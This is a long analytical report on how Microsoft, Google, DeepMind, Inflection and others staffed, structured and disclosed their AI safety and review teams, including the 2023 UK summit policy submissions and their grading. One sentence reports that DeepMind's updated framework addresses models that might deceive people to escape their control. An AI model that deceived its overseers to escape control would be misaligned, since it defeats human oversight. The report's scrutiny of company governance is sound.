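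According to a summary by the Indian news site Madhyamam Online, the New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Madhyamam Online dates Microsoft's confirmation to after the New Yorker article, but Shaw had given it in 2024. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the Indian release was one of the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman briefly in 2023.

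In its summit submission, Microsoft accurately stated that the companies had used the review process for GPT-4. It also stated that reviews came before release. That was the rule, but Microsoft had broken it with an early version of GPT-4 about a year before it wrote to the UK government. Leaving this out made the process sound more reliable than it had been. Microsoft could have argued that a small trial is not a release, but Shaw didn't, and the argument would have been awkward. Microsoft listed gradual release in the submission as one of the ways it managed the risks of Bing Chat, and a gradual release protects people only if the checks come before the first group of users.

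It isn't clear whether the people who wrote the submission knew about the trial. Shaw's phrase "after more research" suggests that some people at Microsoft didn't know about it even in 2024. If so, the company had no ready record of where it had deployed one of the world's most capable models, and a review process can't work well without such a record.

Microsoft told the UK government that the joint board's processes went back to 2021, but Shaw credited the approval in early 2023 to a predecessor of the board. The companies may have renamed or reorganised the same group. The part of Microsoft's May 2024 transparency report about its work with OpenAI does not mention the board and refers instead to each company's own safety rules. The report came out a month before Kokotajlo's account, so the omission was not a response to it. The 2026 report's section on release reviews does not mention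 the board either, and it is unclear whether the board still meets.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

In the India test, the review came too late. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, complained about how the company handles problems found after launch. Jones did not work on Copilot Designer, an image generator based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, but had been testing it in his own time. In December 2023 he began reporting internally that it produced violent and sexualised pictures, sometimes from prompts that hadn't asked for them.

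On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, and to Microsoft's board of directors. He said he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and that it had refused. He also wanted Microsoft to warn users and to change the app's age rating, which listed it as suitable for everyone. Earlier, he had published an open letter asking OpenAI to take DALL-E 3 offline, but deleted it after Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

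Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies. It said it had strong internal channels for investigating safety problems and encouraged Jones to use them. The reply did not address his complaint that he had already reported the problem internally and the product was still available. Within days, the company blocked some of the prompts that had appeared in press coverage of his findings.

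Copilot Designer had been through the process that Microsoft describes. In October 2023, when the product was called Bing Image Creator, Microsoft used it as an example of the AI Red Team's work. Microsoft wrote that the team had built on OpenAI's testing of DALL-E 3 and had worked with experts from across the company. The red team may have missed what Jones found, or it may have reported the same thing and others decided to launch anyway. Microsoft has not published the team's findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the testing was too weak or the testers had too little authority.

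The NewsGuard test concerned political falsehoods in a related product, not violent or sexual images, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Two years later, Microsoft reported that it had updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. It did not say how many employees had raised such concerns, or how often a product changed as a result.

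## Google's progress reports, the pledge of 200 staff and the Responsible Innovation team

Google has disclosed more than Microsoft about its reviewers' decisions and has named products they rejected. Its staff figures are harder to follow because it gave the number 200 for two different groups in 2021 and 2022. In January 2024 it broke up its main AI review team, about a year after reporting that the team had expanded.

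### The pledge to double the research staff

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the harm that AI systems can do. According to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (June 2022), Google dismissed Gebru and, months later, Mitchell after a disagreement over their paper on large language models. Google disputes that account. In February 2021 the company put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak. Grant and Bass (2021) described the change as an attempt to stabilise the teams in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*.

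That May, at a Wall Street Journal event, Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase their funding over the coming years. She didn't set a deadline or give a funding figure. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the 2018 walkouts by Google employees, said the company was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated".

Around the end of the year, Google mentioned the dispute in its yearly progress report, the *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). The sentence begins "after a prominent researcher left Google in the past year" and then lists what the company had changed. Google didn't name the researcher, and it mentioned only one although both leaders of the team had gone. By writing "left", Google also avoided the question of whether it had fired anyone, so a reader who had never heard of Gebru could easily assume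 an ordinary resignation.

Google said it had made its process for reviewing research papers more consistent and transparent, appointed human resources specialists to look at certain sensitive departures, and more than doubled the team that tries to retain employees. Former staff dispute the first claim. Alex Hanna, a research scientist who left the Ethical AI team in February 2022, told Tech Brew that the approval process for papers was "arbitrary" and that a paper's reception depended heavily on who reviewed it. Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed the process.

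It is odd that Google refused to describe the new process, because it had already announced the change in its own report. But the refusal doesn't prove that the announcement was false, since press offices often decline to discuss internal procedures.

In the same report, Google wrote that Croak's organisation was "growing to 200 experts". Hanna said of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." Dylan Baker, a software engineer who left at the same time, hadn't seen much progress either. Both had gone to work at a research institute that Gebru founded, so they were hardly neutral, and their direct knowledge ended nine months after the pledge. Still, Google gave Tech Brew no headcount that would contradict them. Croak replied that the company was "continuing to grow our teams" and increasing its investment, which could be true even if her staff had grown only slightly.

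Even if Hanna was right, Google had not broken the pledge by June 2022, because Croak had set no deadline. Baker thought the number of staff mattered less than it seemed. He said the balance of power in the company would stay the same whatever Google did on paper and however much money it gave the team.

### The other 200

Google also wrote in a blog post, *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, that "more than 200 Googlers across the company" had full-time roles putting responsible AI practices into operation, which makes it sound as if the company had fulfilled its pledge.

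The post dates from around the middle of 2022. In it, Google looks back on a summit held that May, and Google cited the post in its progress report at the end of the year. The training figures also fit this date. According to the post, more than 13,000 employees had taken a set of puzzles about the company's AI Principles, compared with 6,000 in the 2021 report and over 20,000 in the 2022 report.

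The two figures of 200 describe different groups. Croak's pledge was about one research organisation, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. The blog post covers people anywhere in the company, which would include those who reviewed products. The main review team, Responsible Innovation, was separate from Croak's. In *Responsible AI*, Croak and Gennai (2023) presented the next progress report to the public, with Croak signing as head of the research organisation and Jen Gennai as head of Responsible Innovation.

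It is unclear whether the later figure includes Croak's researchers. Writing papers about bias may not count as putting anything into operation, although Google described her organisation's job as the technical realisation of the AI Principles. If the researchers are included, 100 of them plus just over 100 people elsewhere would be enough to reach the total, without any of the pledged growth. If they are not, Google had more than 200 other specialists in addition to Croak's staff. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the research staff had doubled or hadn't grown at all.

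On its own, the blog post's statement is fairly good. It gives the number of staff, says they work full time and indicates what kind of work they do. Microsoft reported 129 full-time staff a year later, but neither company explained which jobs it had included, so the figures don't show that Google had a much larger programme.

Google was also unusually clear about its volunteers. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports 423 "Principles Pioneers", employees who helped test products for unfairness and other harms. They volunteered under a company policy that lets employees spend 20% of their working hours on a project of their choice, if their manager agrees. If every volunteer used the whole allowance, the 423 were equivalent to about 85 full-time staff. A year earlier there had been 75 volunteers, equivalent to 15 full-time staff on the same assumption.

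Microsoft never published the share of time its champions spent on responsible AI, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them. Google was less clear in its 2021 report, where it described what appears to be the same group as more than 70 "trusted and trained" advisers and didn't mention that they were part-time volunteers.

### How an AI Principles review worked

Google published its AI Principles in 2018. They contained seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application the company promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Jen Gennai founded the Responsible Innovation team the same year, with about six full-time employees, to put the principles into practice. A profile on Google's website, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, lists the team's expertise as ethics, human rights, user research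 and racial justice.

Google arranged its reviews in three tiers. The first consisted of privacy, user experience and trust and safety specialists inside the product teams. The second included the Responsible Innovation team and specialist committees for areas such as health and cloud computing. The third was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives.

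A product team could get informal advice first, or ask a group called ProFair to test its system for bias. Before launch, it could request a formal review. The reviewers rated the risk, which Google defined as the size of a possible harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. They also considered the harm of not launching. For example, an AI tool that helps doctors diagnose a disease might raise privacy concerns, but withholding it could leave some patients worse off.

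If the reviewers found a medium or high risk, they worked with the product team to reduce it. Google's blog post from mid-2022 listed three possible results of a review: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. In the progress report a few months later, "more holistic rework" replaced non-approval. The report's list therefore no longer included a plain refusal, since a team that has to rework its product can try again, though the difference may be only in the wording.

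The Advanced Technology Review Council made the final decision on cases that might affect several parts of the business. Google Cloud had its own committees. One had four senior executives who reviewed custom AI projects for individual customers, and all four had to agree before a project could go ahead.

Some of these bodies refused products. In 2019 a Google Cloud committee rejected a product that would assess people's creditworthiness because it could have treated people unequally by race or gender, and it confirmed the decision in 2020. The customer projects committee then rejected many requests for similar systems, and Google Cloud eventually paused all custom work of this kind. In 2018 the council had backed a proposal not to sell general-purpose facial recognition. The company later released a much narrower tool that recognises celebrities, available only to approved customers.

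These examples are better evidence of authority than anything in Microsoft's accounts of its release decisions, because in each case Google gave up possible sales. But business and product executives made the final decisions, with advice from ethics specialists. Google also chose the examples, and it didn't report how often the executives overruled a reviewer.

In 2021 the council decided that research on language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review. The council reviewed LaMDA, a conversational model, twice in 2022, and the model went through eleven AI Principles reviews in all. In its report, Google wrote that the council had put careful development and testing ahead of speed.

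Google relaxed a restriction on its image generators under pressure from users and competitors. Reviewers saw that tools such as Imagen could produce deepfakes and pornographic pictures, and Google at first blocked the tools from drawing people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried them were disappointed, especially because other companies' models had no such limit. Researchers then used 20,000 artificial faces to test whether software could detect and block realistic ones. The software worked well enough for Google to allow pictures of people as long as their faces weren't photorealistic. The company still decided not to release Imagen to the public, partly because it tended to draw people with lighter skin.

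A year later, Google described weighing the risk of deepfakes against the benefits of realistic images for small businesses and creators. It had agreed to release the technology with testing, filters and other safeguards. This may have been reasonable, since Google had developed an invisible watermark for AI-generated pictures in the meantime. But a company may reverse a refusal described in one year's report by the time it publishes the next.

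### Requests, requirements and results

For several years, most reviews took place because a product team asked for one. In the 2021 report, Google "encouraged" all employees to use the process. By contrast, a separate council checked every project for privacy problems.

The researchers in Croak's organisation had even less power over products. Blake Lemoine, then a senior engineer there, told Tech Brew that divisions such as Search and YouTube didn't have to get ethics reviews from his colleagues. The researchers had to persuade product teams that ethics would make a product better. If a team wasn't persuaded, he said, "it's not like they stop making the product". Lemoine still thought Google was heading in the right direction, and he named YouTube as one of the exceptions that did seek advice.

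Google's formal review process became stricter in 2023. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) states that the company reviewed all generative AI projects. The table compares how Google described its reviews in the three reports.

| | 2021 report | 2022 report | 2023 report, governance chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central review team | Responsible Innovation | Responsible Innovation | "AI governance teams" |
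| Highest authority | Advanced Technology Review Council | Advanced Technology Review Council | "Senior-management oversight" |
| When a review takes place | Employees encouraged to seek one | Often at the product team's request | For every generative AI project |
| Reviews during the year | No number | Hundreds | More than 500 |
| Results | Examples of refusals | Most approved if the team follows suggestions | Examples, but no breakdown |

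Google wrote that it completed more than twice as many reviews in 2023 as in 2022. If the 2023 total was below 600, the 2022 total was below 300. That is hard to reconcile with the mid-2022 blog post, which mentions "thousands of previous AI Principles reviews" since 2019. Even 2,000 reviews over three and a half years would average about 570 a year, almost twice the highest likely figure for 2022. Google's workload probably didn't halve just as it began building generative AI products. The "thousands" more likely include reviews by Google Cloud and other divisions, or informal consultations, while the yearly totals cover only the central team.

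The rise to more than 500 is also partly due to the new rule requiring a review for every generative AI project. The total would have risen even if Google had built no more AI products than before.

Google disclosed more than Microsoft about the results of its reviews. It said that most ended in approval on the condition that the product team followed the reviewers' suggestions, but not how many of the rest it refused. For datasets and models, the usual condition was to publish a data card or model card, a document that explains where the data came from or how the model performs. The number of reviews with this condition rose by 68% in the year before the blog post. Such a document can warn users that a system works badly for some groups, but it doesn't improve the system.

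Other conditions limited who could use a product. When Google developed a service that dubs videos into other languages and alters the speaker's lips to match, reviewers at first approved it only for research and education. Researchers had found that it helped people learn English, but the same technology could produce convincing deepfakes.

### The break-up of Responsible Innovation

In the 2022 report, Google wrote that it had expanded the Responsible Innovation team, but it gave no figure for the expansion. It also wrote that it had recently moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, and called the move "a milestone moment" that reflected the growing maturity of its approach.

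Some of the team's members feared that the move would favour protecting Google over protecting consumers, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a January 2024 Wired article. A compliance office exists largely to keep a company out of legal trouble, and a product can be harmful without being illegal. But employees are used to following instructions from a compliance office, while an ethics team may have to rely on persuasion.

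Wired, citing four people familiar with the changes, reported that Gennai had suddenly left her role that month and that Google was restructuring the team. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, a summary of the article, reports that about 10% of the staff would stay and 90% would move to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of Google's services. The team had about 30 members, so around three would have stayed. Sara Tangdall, its lead ethics specialist, had also left that month to join Salesforce. Nobody reported any lay-offs.

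Google confirmed the reorganisation but did not confirm the concerns about it. Its spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said the company was moving its responsible AI work into an established trust and safety programme, which would strengthen the work and extend it across the business. He declined to say who would manage the reviews. According to BTW Media, hundreds of other Google employees worked on AI oversight, but Responsible Innovation was the most prominent team and covered all the company's core services.

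The 2022 report was not false on this point. The team grew at some stage from about six people to about 30, and Google did not split it up until about a year after the report came out.

The 2023 report is harder to defend. Google published it in January 2024, the same month as the break-up, and celebrated the doubling of reviews without naming in its governance chapter the team that had carried them out. In that chapter, the name "Responsible Innovation" appears only in the titles of training materials, such as the puzzle game for employees, and the Advanced Technology Review Council does not appear at all. Google wrote that it was working to "integrate and expand" its AI Principles work across different functions. Readers who already knew about the reorganisation could recognise it in that phrase, but others could not have learned from it that the review team was losing its leader and most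 of its members.

If all 30 members of the Responsible Innovation team had done nothing but reviews in 2023, each of the 500 reviews would have received about 15 working days of one person's time. The true figure was lower, because the team also ran training and wrote guidance. Google didn't disclose how many of the 27 people who moved to Trust and Safety continued to review products, so it is unclear whether the time per review rose or fell after the move.

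In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". These teams presumably included Croak's organisation, which was part of the research division. Google said it had also recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing. The post matches Wired's account of where the staff went, but it doesn't name Responsible Innovation or give the number of people who moved.

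In August 2026, Google's website still carried the profile saying that Gennai "now leads" the team, more than two and a half years after she had left the role. This was probably neglect rather than an attempt to mislead, but anyone using the page to find out who reviewed Google's AI would have got the wrong answer.

### The new AI Principles

On 4 February 2025, Google published new AI Principles alongside its progress report for 2024. The new version dropped the list of four applications that the company would not pursue. In the announcement, Google (2025) promised instead to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks. It would also consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on general-purpose technology already widely available.

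Under the old principles, Google already weighed how unique a technology was and whether the company was supplying a general tool or a custom system, but the prohibitions also applied. In 2023, a reviewer who decided that the main purpose of a system was to injure people could object on that ground, whatever the claimed benefits. Under the new version, the reviewer would have to argue that the risks were too great compared with the benefits, and a senior executive might disagree.

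The change also removed the basis for some of the reviewers' earlier work. In 2022 the Responsible Innovation team was testing a method for deciding which projects fell under the ban on surveillance. Reviewers looked first at what a system would be used for, then who would use it, and finally safeguards such as compulsory face blurring. They had applied the method to Dynamic World, a set of maps made from satellite images, and concluded that its environmental benefits outweighed the potential for harm. The same questions would still be useful in a general risk assessment, but a poor answer would no longer put a project in a category that Google had publicly ruled out.

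Google kept its product policies and terms of use, which prohibit illegal use of its services, among other things. These rules apply to customers, whereas the old list limited what Google itself would build.

The change in principles affects what a count of Google's AI reviews means, though not how many people carry them out. In 2023, Google conducted more than 500 reviews of products against principles that included four prohibitions. The same number of reviews under the new principles would hold products to a weaker standard, even if Google employed more people to do them.

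### Growth at Google DeepMind

The most precise growth rates for safety staff at Google came from its researchers rather than a corporate report. In August 2024, members of Google DeepMind published *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The post describes their work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They wrote that their teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024.

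When a reader asked how many people that was, the reply was that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The growth rates were calculated using "one specific but arbitrary" boundary, though other boundaries would probably give similar results. The figures left out people who worked on the safety of present-day AI.

Together, the two rates amount to about 90% growth in 20 months. On the lowest estimate, the teams grew from 16 people to 30, and on the highest, from 26 to 50. Microsoft's responsible AI community grew by only 16.6% in the second half of 2023, but that was about 58 people, at least twice as many as Google DeepMind's teams added in the full 20 months. Percentages make a small team's growth look large, so they are of little use without the starting number.

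The researchers' answer is still a better disclosure than most in Google's official reports. They said whom they counted, admitted that where to draw the boundary was a choice, and gave a range. That choice matters a good deal, since the upper figure is two-thirds higher than the lower one for the same laboratory on the same day.

In February 2025 the group was recruiting again. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, it described itself as the laboratory's primary team for technical work on severe harms from AI. It mainly wanted engineers at first and expected a more even mix of engineers and scientists later in the year. The vacancies suggest that the team planned to keep growing, but they are weaker evidence than a headcount because new employees may replace others who leave.

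DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gives a more recent press figure for a different team. It reported in August 2026 that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division in charge of lobbying and public policy. The Wall Street Journal had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's article. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users.

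Employees told managers that the change would make them less independent and less able to see what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, reports the same worries about access and adds that the team might become worse at detecting threats. The email is strong evidence that Google planned the move. The employees' fears are predictions that could prove wrong if Google guarantees the team's access to new models.

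In 2024 Google said that responsible AI staff should be close to where the models are built, but its plan two years later moved such staff further away, to global affairs. That division had included this kind of work before, when its Office of Compliance and Integrity housed the Responsible Innovation team, as the news digest OODA Loop noted in 2024.

Comparing the 90 people with Croak's 200 does not establish that Google cut its staff by more than half. Some of the 90 may once have worked for her, since Google moved its responsible AI researchers to the laboratory in 2024, but others may have joined from elsewhere, and some of her former staff may now work in different research groups. The 90 also cannot be added to the 30 to 50 safety researchers of 2024, because it is unclear whether the two groups overlap.

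## The safety policies seven companies sent to the UK government in 2023

In October 2023 seven companies described to the UK government how they kept their frontier models safe. The government had not asked how many people worked on safety. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave no figure, and Anthropic gave none in its answer about scaling up its models. The submissions are more informative about how much authority safety teams had. Inflection made the strongest claim, that its safety team could force it to delay a launch, but most of the company's staff left for Microsoft less than five months later.

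### What the government asked

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a short web page with links to the companies' policies, lists the nine areas in the request:

- responsible capability scaling: managing risk as models become more capable
- model evaluations and red teaming: testing models for dangerous abilities and failures
- model reporting and information sharing: telling governments and users what a model can do
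- security controls: protecting systems, including model weights
- reporting structure for vulnerabilities: giving outsiders a way to report flaws
- identifiers of AI-generated material: showing that AI made or altered something
- research on the risks posed by AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse of models after release
- data input controls and audits: finding and removing training data that could make a model more dangerous

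Staffing is not on the list or in the detailed questions, judging by Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which appears to reproduce the government's questions above the company's answers. The government asked when a company would consider it unsafe to continue developing or deploying a model, how quickly it dealt with misuse, and how it measured whether its monitoring worked. On research, it told companies to include non-financial support, such as computing power. It also asked about "governance processes" for handling vulnerabilities and misuse, so a company could have explained who was in charge, but no question required staff numbers or names.

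On 27 October the government also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a longer paper with the same title as the web page. It describes practices that companies might adopt in each area. Internal governance is the last of seven kinds of practice under capability scaling. The government suggests that companies commit to "robust internal accountability and governance mechanisms", such as internal risk governance, record-keeping and independent audits. The summary of this practice doesn't name a post that a company should create, such as a chief risk officer, or suggest how many people the work needs. Elsewhere the government advises companies to devote resources to assessing risks before they develop a model, but doesn't specify what resources.

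Six of the nine areas came from the White House commitments of July 2023. In those commitments, the promise to empower trust and safety teams appeared under research on societal risks. The British paper has a similar heading, but its summary is about research, tools and outside collaboration rather than teams.

### Why some lists have six companies

The UK Government named six companies in its press release of 27 October, but its policy page lists seven, as does its *Policy Updates* (2023) on the summit's website. The seventh is Inflection, a start-up that was building a personal AI assistant. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, dates the company's document, Inflection (2023), to 30 October. The policy page is still dated 27 October, so officials presumably added Inflection later without changing the date.

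Some developers at the summit are missing from both lists. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), Mistral and xAI took part in a session on 2 November, but the policy page has nothing from either company. It is unclear whether the government asked them for a policy.

### What the companies disclosed

Microsoft's submission doesn't give a headcount, although the company had published one in a blog post five months earlier, in May 2023. The submission links to that post, but only in a footnote about Microsoft's Responsible AI Council.

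OpenAI (2023) promised a share of its computing power to a new safety team but didn't give the team's size. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that it had "a number of teams" working full time on research into AI ethics, safety and governance. Meta (2023) named two teams but didn't say what those teams could decide.

Anthropic published nine separate responses, which it had first sent in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). Anthropic's entry in the table covers the first response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which deals with when the company would pause.

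| Company | Safety headcount | Main teams and councils | People named | Reporting lines | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None | AWS Trust & Safety; central security team | None | Not stated | Significant security risks must be dealt with before launch; no decision-maker given |
| Anthropic (capability scaling) | None | None | None | Not stated | Company commits to pause or delay; no decision-maker given |
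| Google DeepMind | None | Responsible Development and Innovation team; Responsibility and Safety Council; AI Red Teams | None | Risk assessments go to the council | Council recommends whether to proceed |
| Inflection | None | In-house safety team | None | Independent of product and technical teams; no superior given | Failed tests block a launch; team can force a delay |
| Meta | None | Fundamental AI Research; Responsible AI Team | None | Not stated | None described |
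| Microsoft | None | Office of Responsible AI; AI Red Team; Responsible AI Council | Brad Smith, Kevin Scott | Red team independent of model and product groups; no superior given | Joint board with OpenAI reviews the most capable models |
| OpenAI | None | Safety Systems; Superalignment; Preparedness | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike | Not stated | Joint board with Microsoft approves deployment of the most capable models |

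Only four people appear by name, and two of them, Sutskever and Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024. Naming people lets outsiders notice when they leave, though it doesn't prove that they have any influence. If an unnamed head of safety resigns, outsiders may not know that the company's description is out of date.

The verbs in the last column also matter, because a council that "recommends" can be overruled, while a board that "approves" should be able to refuse. Anthropic's commitment to pause is strong, but it binds the company as a whole, and the answer on capability scaling doesn't identify who would decide that a pause was needed. None of the entries shows every step between an employee finding a problem and a person with the power to cancel the release, though Google DeepMind described more of those steps than the others.

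### Amazon

Amazon develops AI models and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In October 2023 its own Titan text models were available only to selected customers as a preview.

Amazon described only one safety team at any length, AWS Trust & Safety. The team investigates outside reports that customers have broken Amazon's rules, and its specialists advise the people who red-team Amazon's systems. Most of this work happens after release and concerns customers' conduct. For testing before release, Amazon wrote that it brought in responsible AI security experts and outside firms when a development team lacked the right knowledge. It also used results from "teams independent of the service team", but didn't name those teams or give their size.

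Under Amazon's firmest rule, testers tried to break into each new product or major feature before launch, and the company had to deal with every significant security risk they found. This would cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to take control of a model, but it might not cover a model that gives good advice on making a weapon, since such a model can still be secure. Amazon did not say who judged whether a risk was significant or whether the fix was good enough.

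The government asked when a company would consider it unsafe to continue. Amazon replied that measuring what models can do was still "an evolving science". It had compared what a malicious person could do with Titan and without it, for instance with the internet alone, and found that Titan added no safety risk. That may well have been true, but it doesn't show what Amazon would do with a more dangerous model.

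Amazon gave exact figures for people outside its workforce but not for its own staff. A programme it ran with the US National Science Foundation funded 70 academics at more than 40 institutions, who produced 283 publications on fairness in AI. These academics were not reviewing Amazon's products before launch. Another programme paid for 65 PhD fellowships. For its own staff, Amazon mentioned "thousands of engineers" committed to machine learning and a "large number" of qualified security testers.

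Amazon told the UK government about its trust and safety team, but later failed Wang and colleagues' indicator on such teams. Its submission contains little evidence that the team had adequate resources or authority, apart from the power to suspend customers who break the rules.

### Google DeepMind's councils

At Google DeepMind, the Responsible Development and Innovation team began a review by working with researchers to find out whether a proposed model might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, the two groups wrote a standard assessment of the risks, benefits and planned safeguards, and updated it as the model developed.

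The assessment then went to the Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of the laboratory's senior leaders that had met regularly for more than five years. The council reviewed the assessment and test results and recommended whether to continue and on what conditions. Google DeepMind didn't explain who received the recommendation or whether anyone had overruled one. It also gave no example of a model the council had stopped, whereas Google's progress reports had named several rejected products.

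Google had set up another council above the laboratory, the Responsible AI Council (the same name as Microsoft's), which included senior executives, to assess new and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models. The submission doesn't mention the Advanced Technology Review Council, which had made Google's final decisions on difficult cases, so the government couldn't tell whether the new council had replaced it.

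Google DeepMind also told the government that "a central team" carried out ethical reviews of new AI before launch. This was presumably Google's Responsible Innovation team, and the statement was probably accurate in October. Less than three months later, in the reorganisation of January 2024, the team lost its leader and most of its members moved to Trust & Safety. The submission contains a hint of this, because Google was "integrating" the evaluation of new models into its existing Trust & Safety procedures, but an official reading that sentence would have had no reason to expect the team's break-up. It is not clear whether Google had already decided on it.

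Google DeepMind could have given the government at least a rough headcount for some of its researchers. A reply to a reader's question under the forum post *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* in August 2024 gave a range of 30 to 50 people. After 37% growth that year, this implies roughly 22 to 36 at the end of 2023, though the estimate doesn't cover everyone doing safety work. The company's submission included AlphaFold's citation count and the energy savings in Google's data centres, but less information about staff numbers than the forum reply.

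Google DeepMind has since disclosed on its *Responsibility & Safety* web page that Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair its council. Responsibility is therefore King's main job, while Ibrahim helps run the whole laboratory. This gives the council access to the top of the company, but it doesn't settle whether the council's recommendations are binding.

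Google DeepMind wrote in its submission that it was also exploring a stricter system for future models. It would assign each model to a risk category before training, based on expected performance, and apply the safeguards for that category. Developers would have to justify relaxing those safeguards to an expert committee.

The laboratory later published its Frontier Safety Framework. In February 2025, Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* reported that an updated version dealt with models that might deceive people to escape their control. Tom Lue, its general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor that a company at the forefront of capabilities also had to be at the forefront of safety.

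Google's August 2026 plan to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of the laboratory could affect the process described to the government. The press accounts don't make clear whether the group includes the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which prepares assessments for the council. If it does, that team will work in the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

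### Inflection's safety team

Inflection described its safety team in stronger terms than any of the larger companies did. It said the team was "not beholden to a product or technical team" and could make "hard, sometimes internally unpopular decisions", which might require the company to delay a launch, or to restrict or scrap a feature. A model that failed the internal tests could not launch.

Inflection's policy covers the safety team's independence and authority, two of the things outsiders most need to know about such a team. But Inflection gave no example of a launch that the team had delayed. It also didn't say who the team reported to, and independence from the product team matters less if both teams report to an executive who is impatient to launch.

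The tests that could block a launch included standards on harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct, and explicit content. Inflection had also investigated whether its models presented a biosecurity risk and was expanding its red-teaming of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is unclear whether a bad result in those areas would have blocked a launch in October 2023 or only later.

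Inflection gave no headcount, but it wrote that the safety team monitored suspicious behaviour "around-the-clock". Keeping one person at a screen for all 168 hours of a week would take at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays or sick leave. The true number could be lower, because Inflection also had automatic alarms that alerted experts on call. The policy is consistent with either a handful of people or dozens handling the monitoring, the red-teaming and the reviews before launch.

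In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Inflection continued as a company, but its policy had described a particular group of people and the authority they held. It is unclear how many of the safety team went to Microsoft, whether Inflection replaced them, and whether the policy remained in force. At least one duty described in the policy had to pass to someone else, because Suleyman had personally reviewed training data with the legal team.

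The move also came soon after several of Inflection's promises were due. The company had planned to open its programme of rewards for reporting flaws to more of the public by the end of 2023, and to release research on the psychological and social effects of personal AI as it entered 2024. It was still recruiting specialist red-teamers and building the research team when it wrote to the government. Staff who moved to Microsoft came under its review process, in which the power to refuse a release is much less clear than in Inflection's policy.

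None of this means the policy was false when Inflection published it, but it does show how long a company can keep getting credit for such a document. Inflection passed Wang and colleagues' indicator on trust and safety teams partly because its team could use "a full range of tools" against malicious users, a phrase that also appears in the policy it sent to the UK. The study covered what companies had published by the end of 2024, nine months after most of Inflection's staff had left.

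### How outsiders graded the submissions

The most systematic assessment was *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Fifteen people compared the policies with 42 practices in the government's companion paper. They gave two points if a policy met a practice, one if it might, and none if it didn't. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The researchers converted each policy's total, out of a maximum of 84, into a percentage and a letter grade.

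| Company | Score | Grade | Main reason for losing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Answered on user data rather than training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Had not yet published a policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Had not yet published its scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Thin answer on model reporting |
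| Meta | 48% | F | Weak on security controls and monitoring misuse |

The researchers scored only the six companies in the press release, so they didn't test Inflection's claims. The differences in the middle of the table are small. OpenAI was about one point (1.2 percentage points) behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that no company met more than 82% of the practices, which is more generous than their scoring allows. Anthropic's 82% is about 69 points, some of which may be for practices it only might have met. It could therefore have fully met as few as 27 of the 42 practices (64%), and at most 34.

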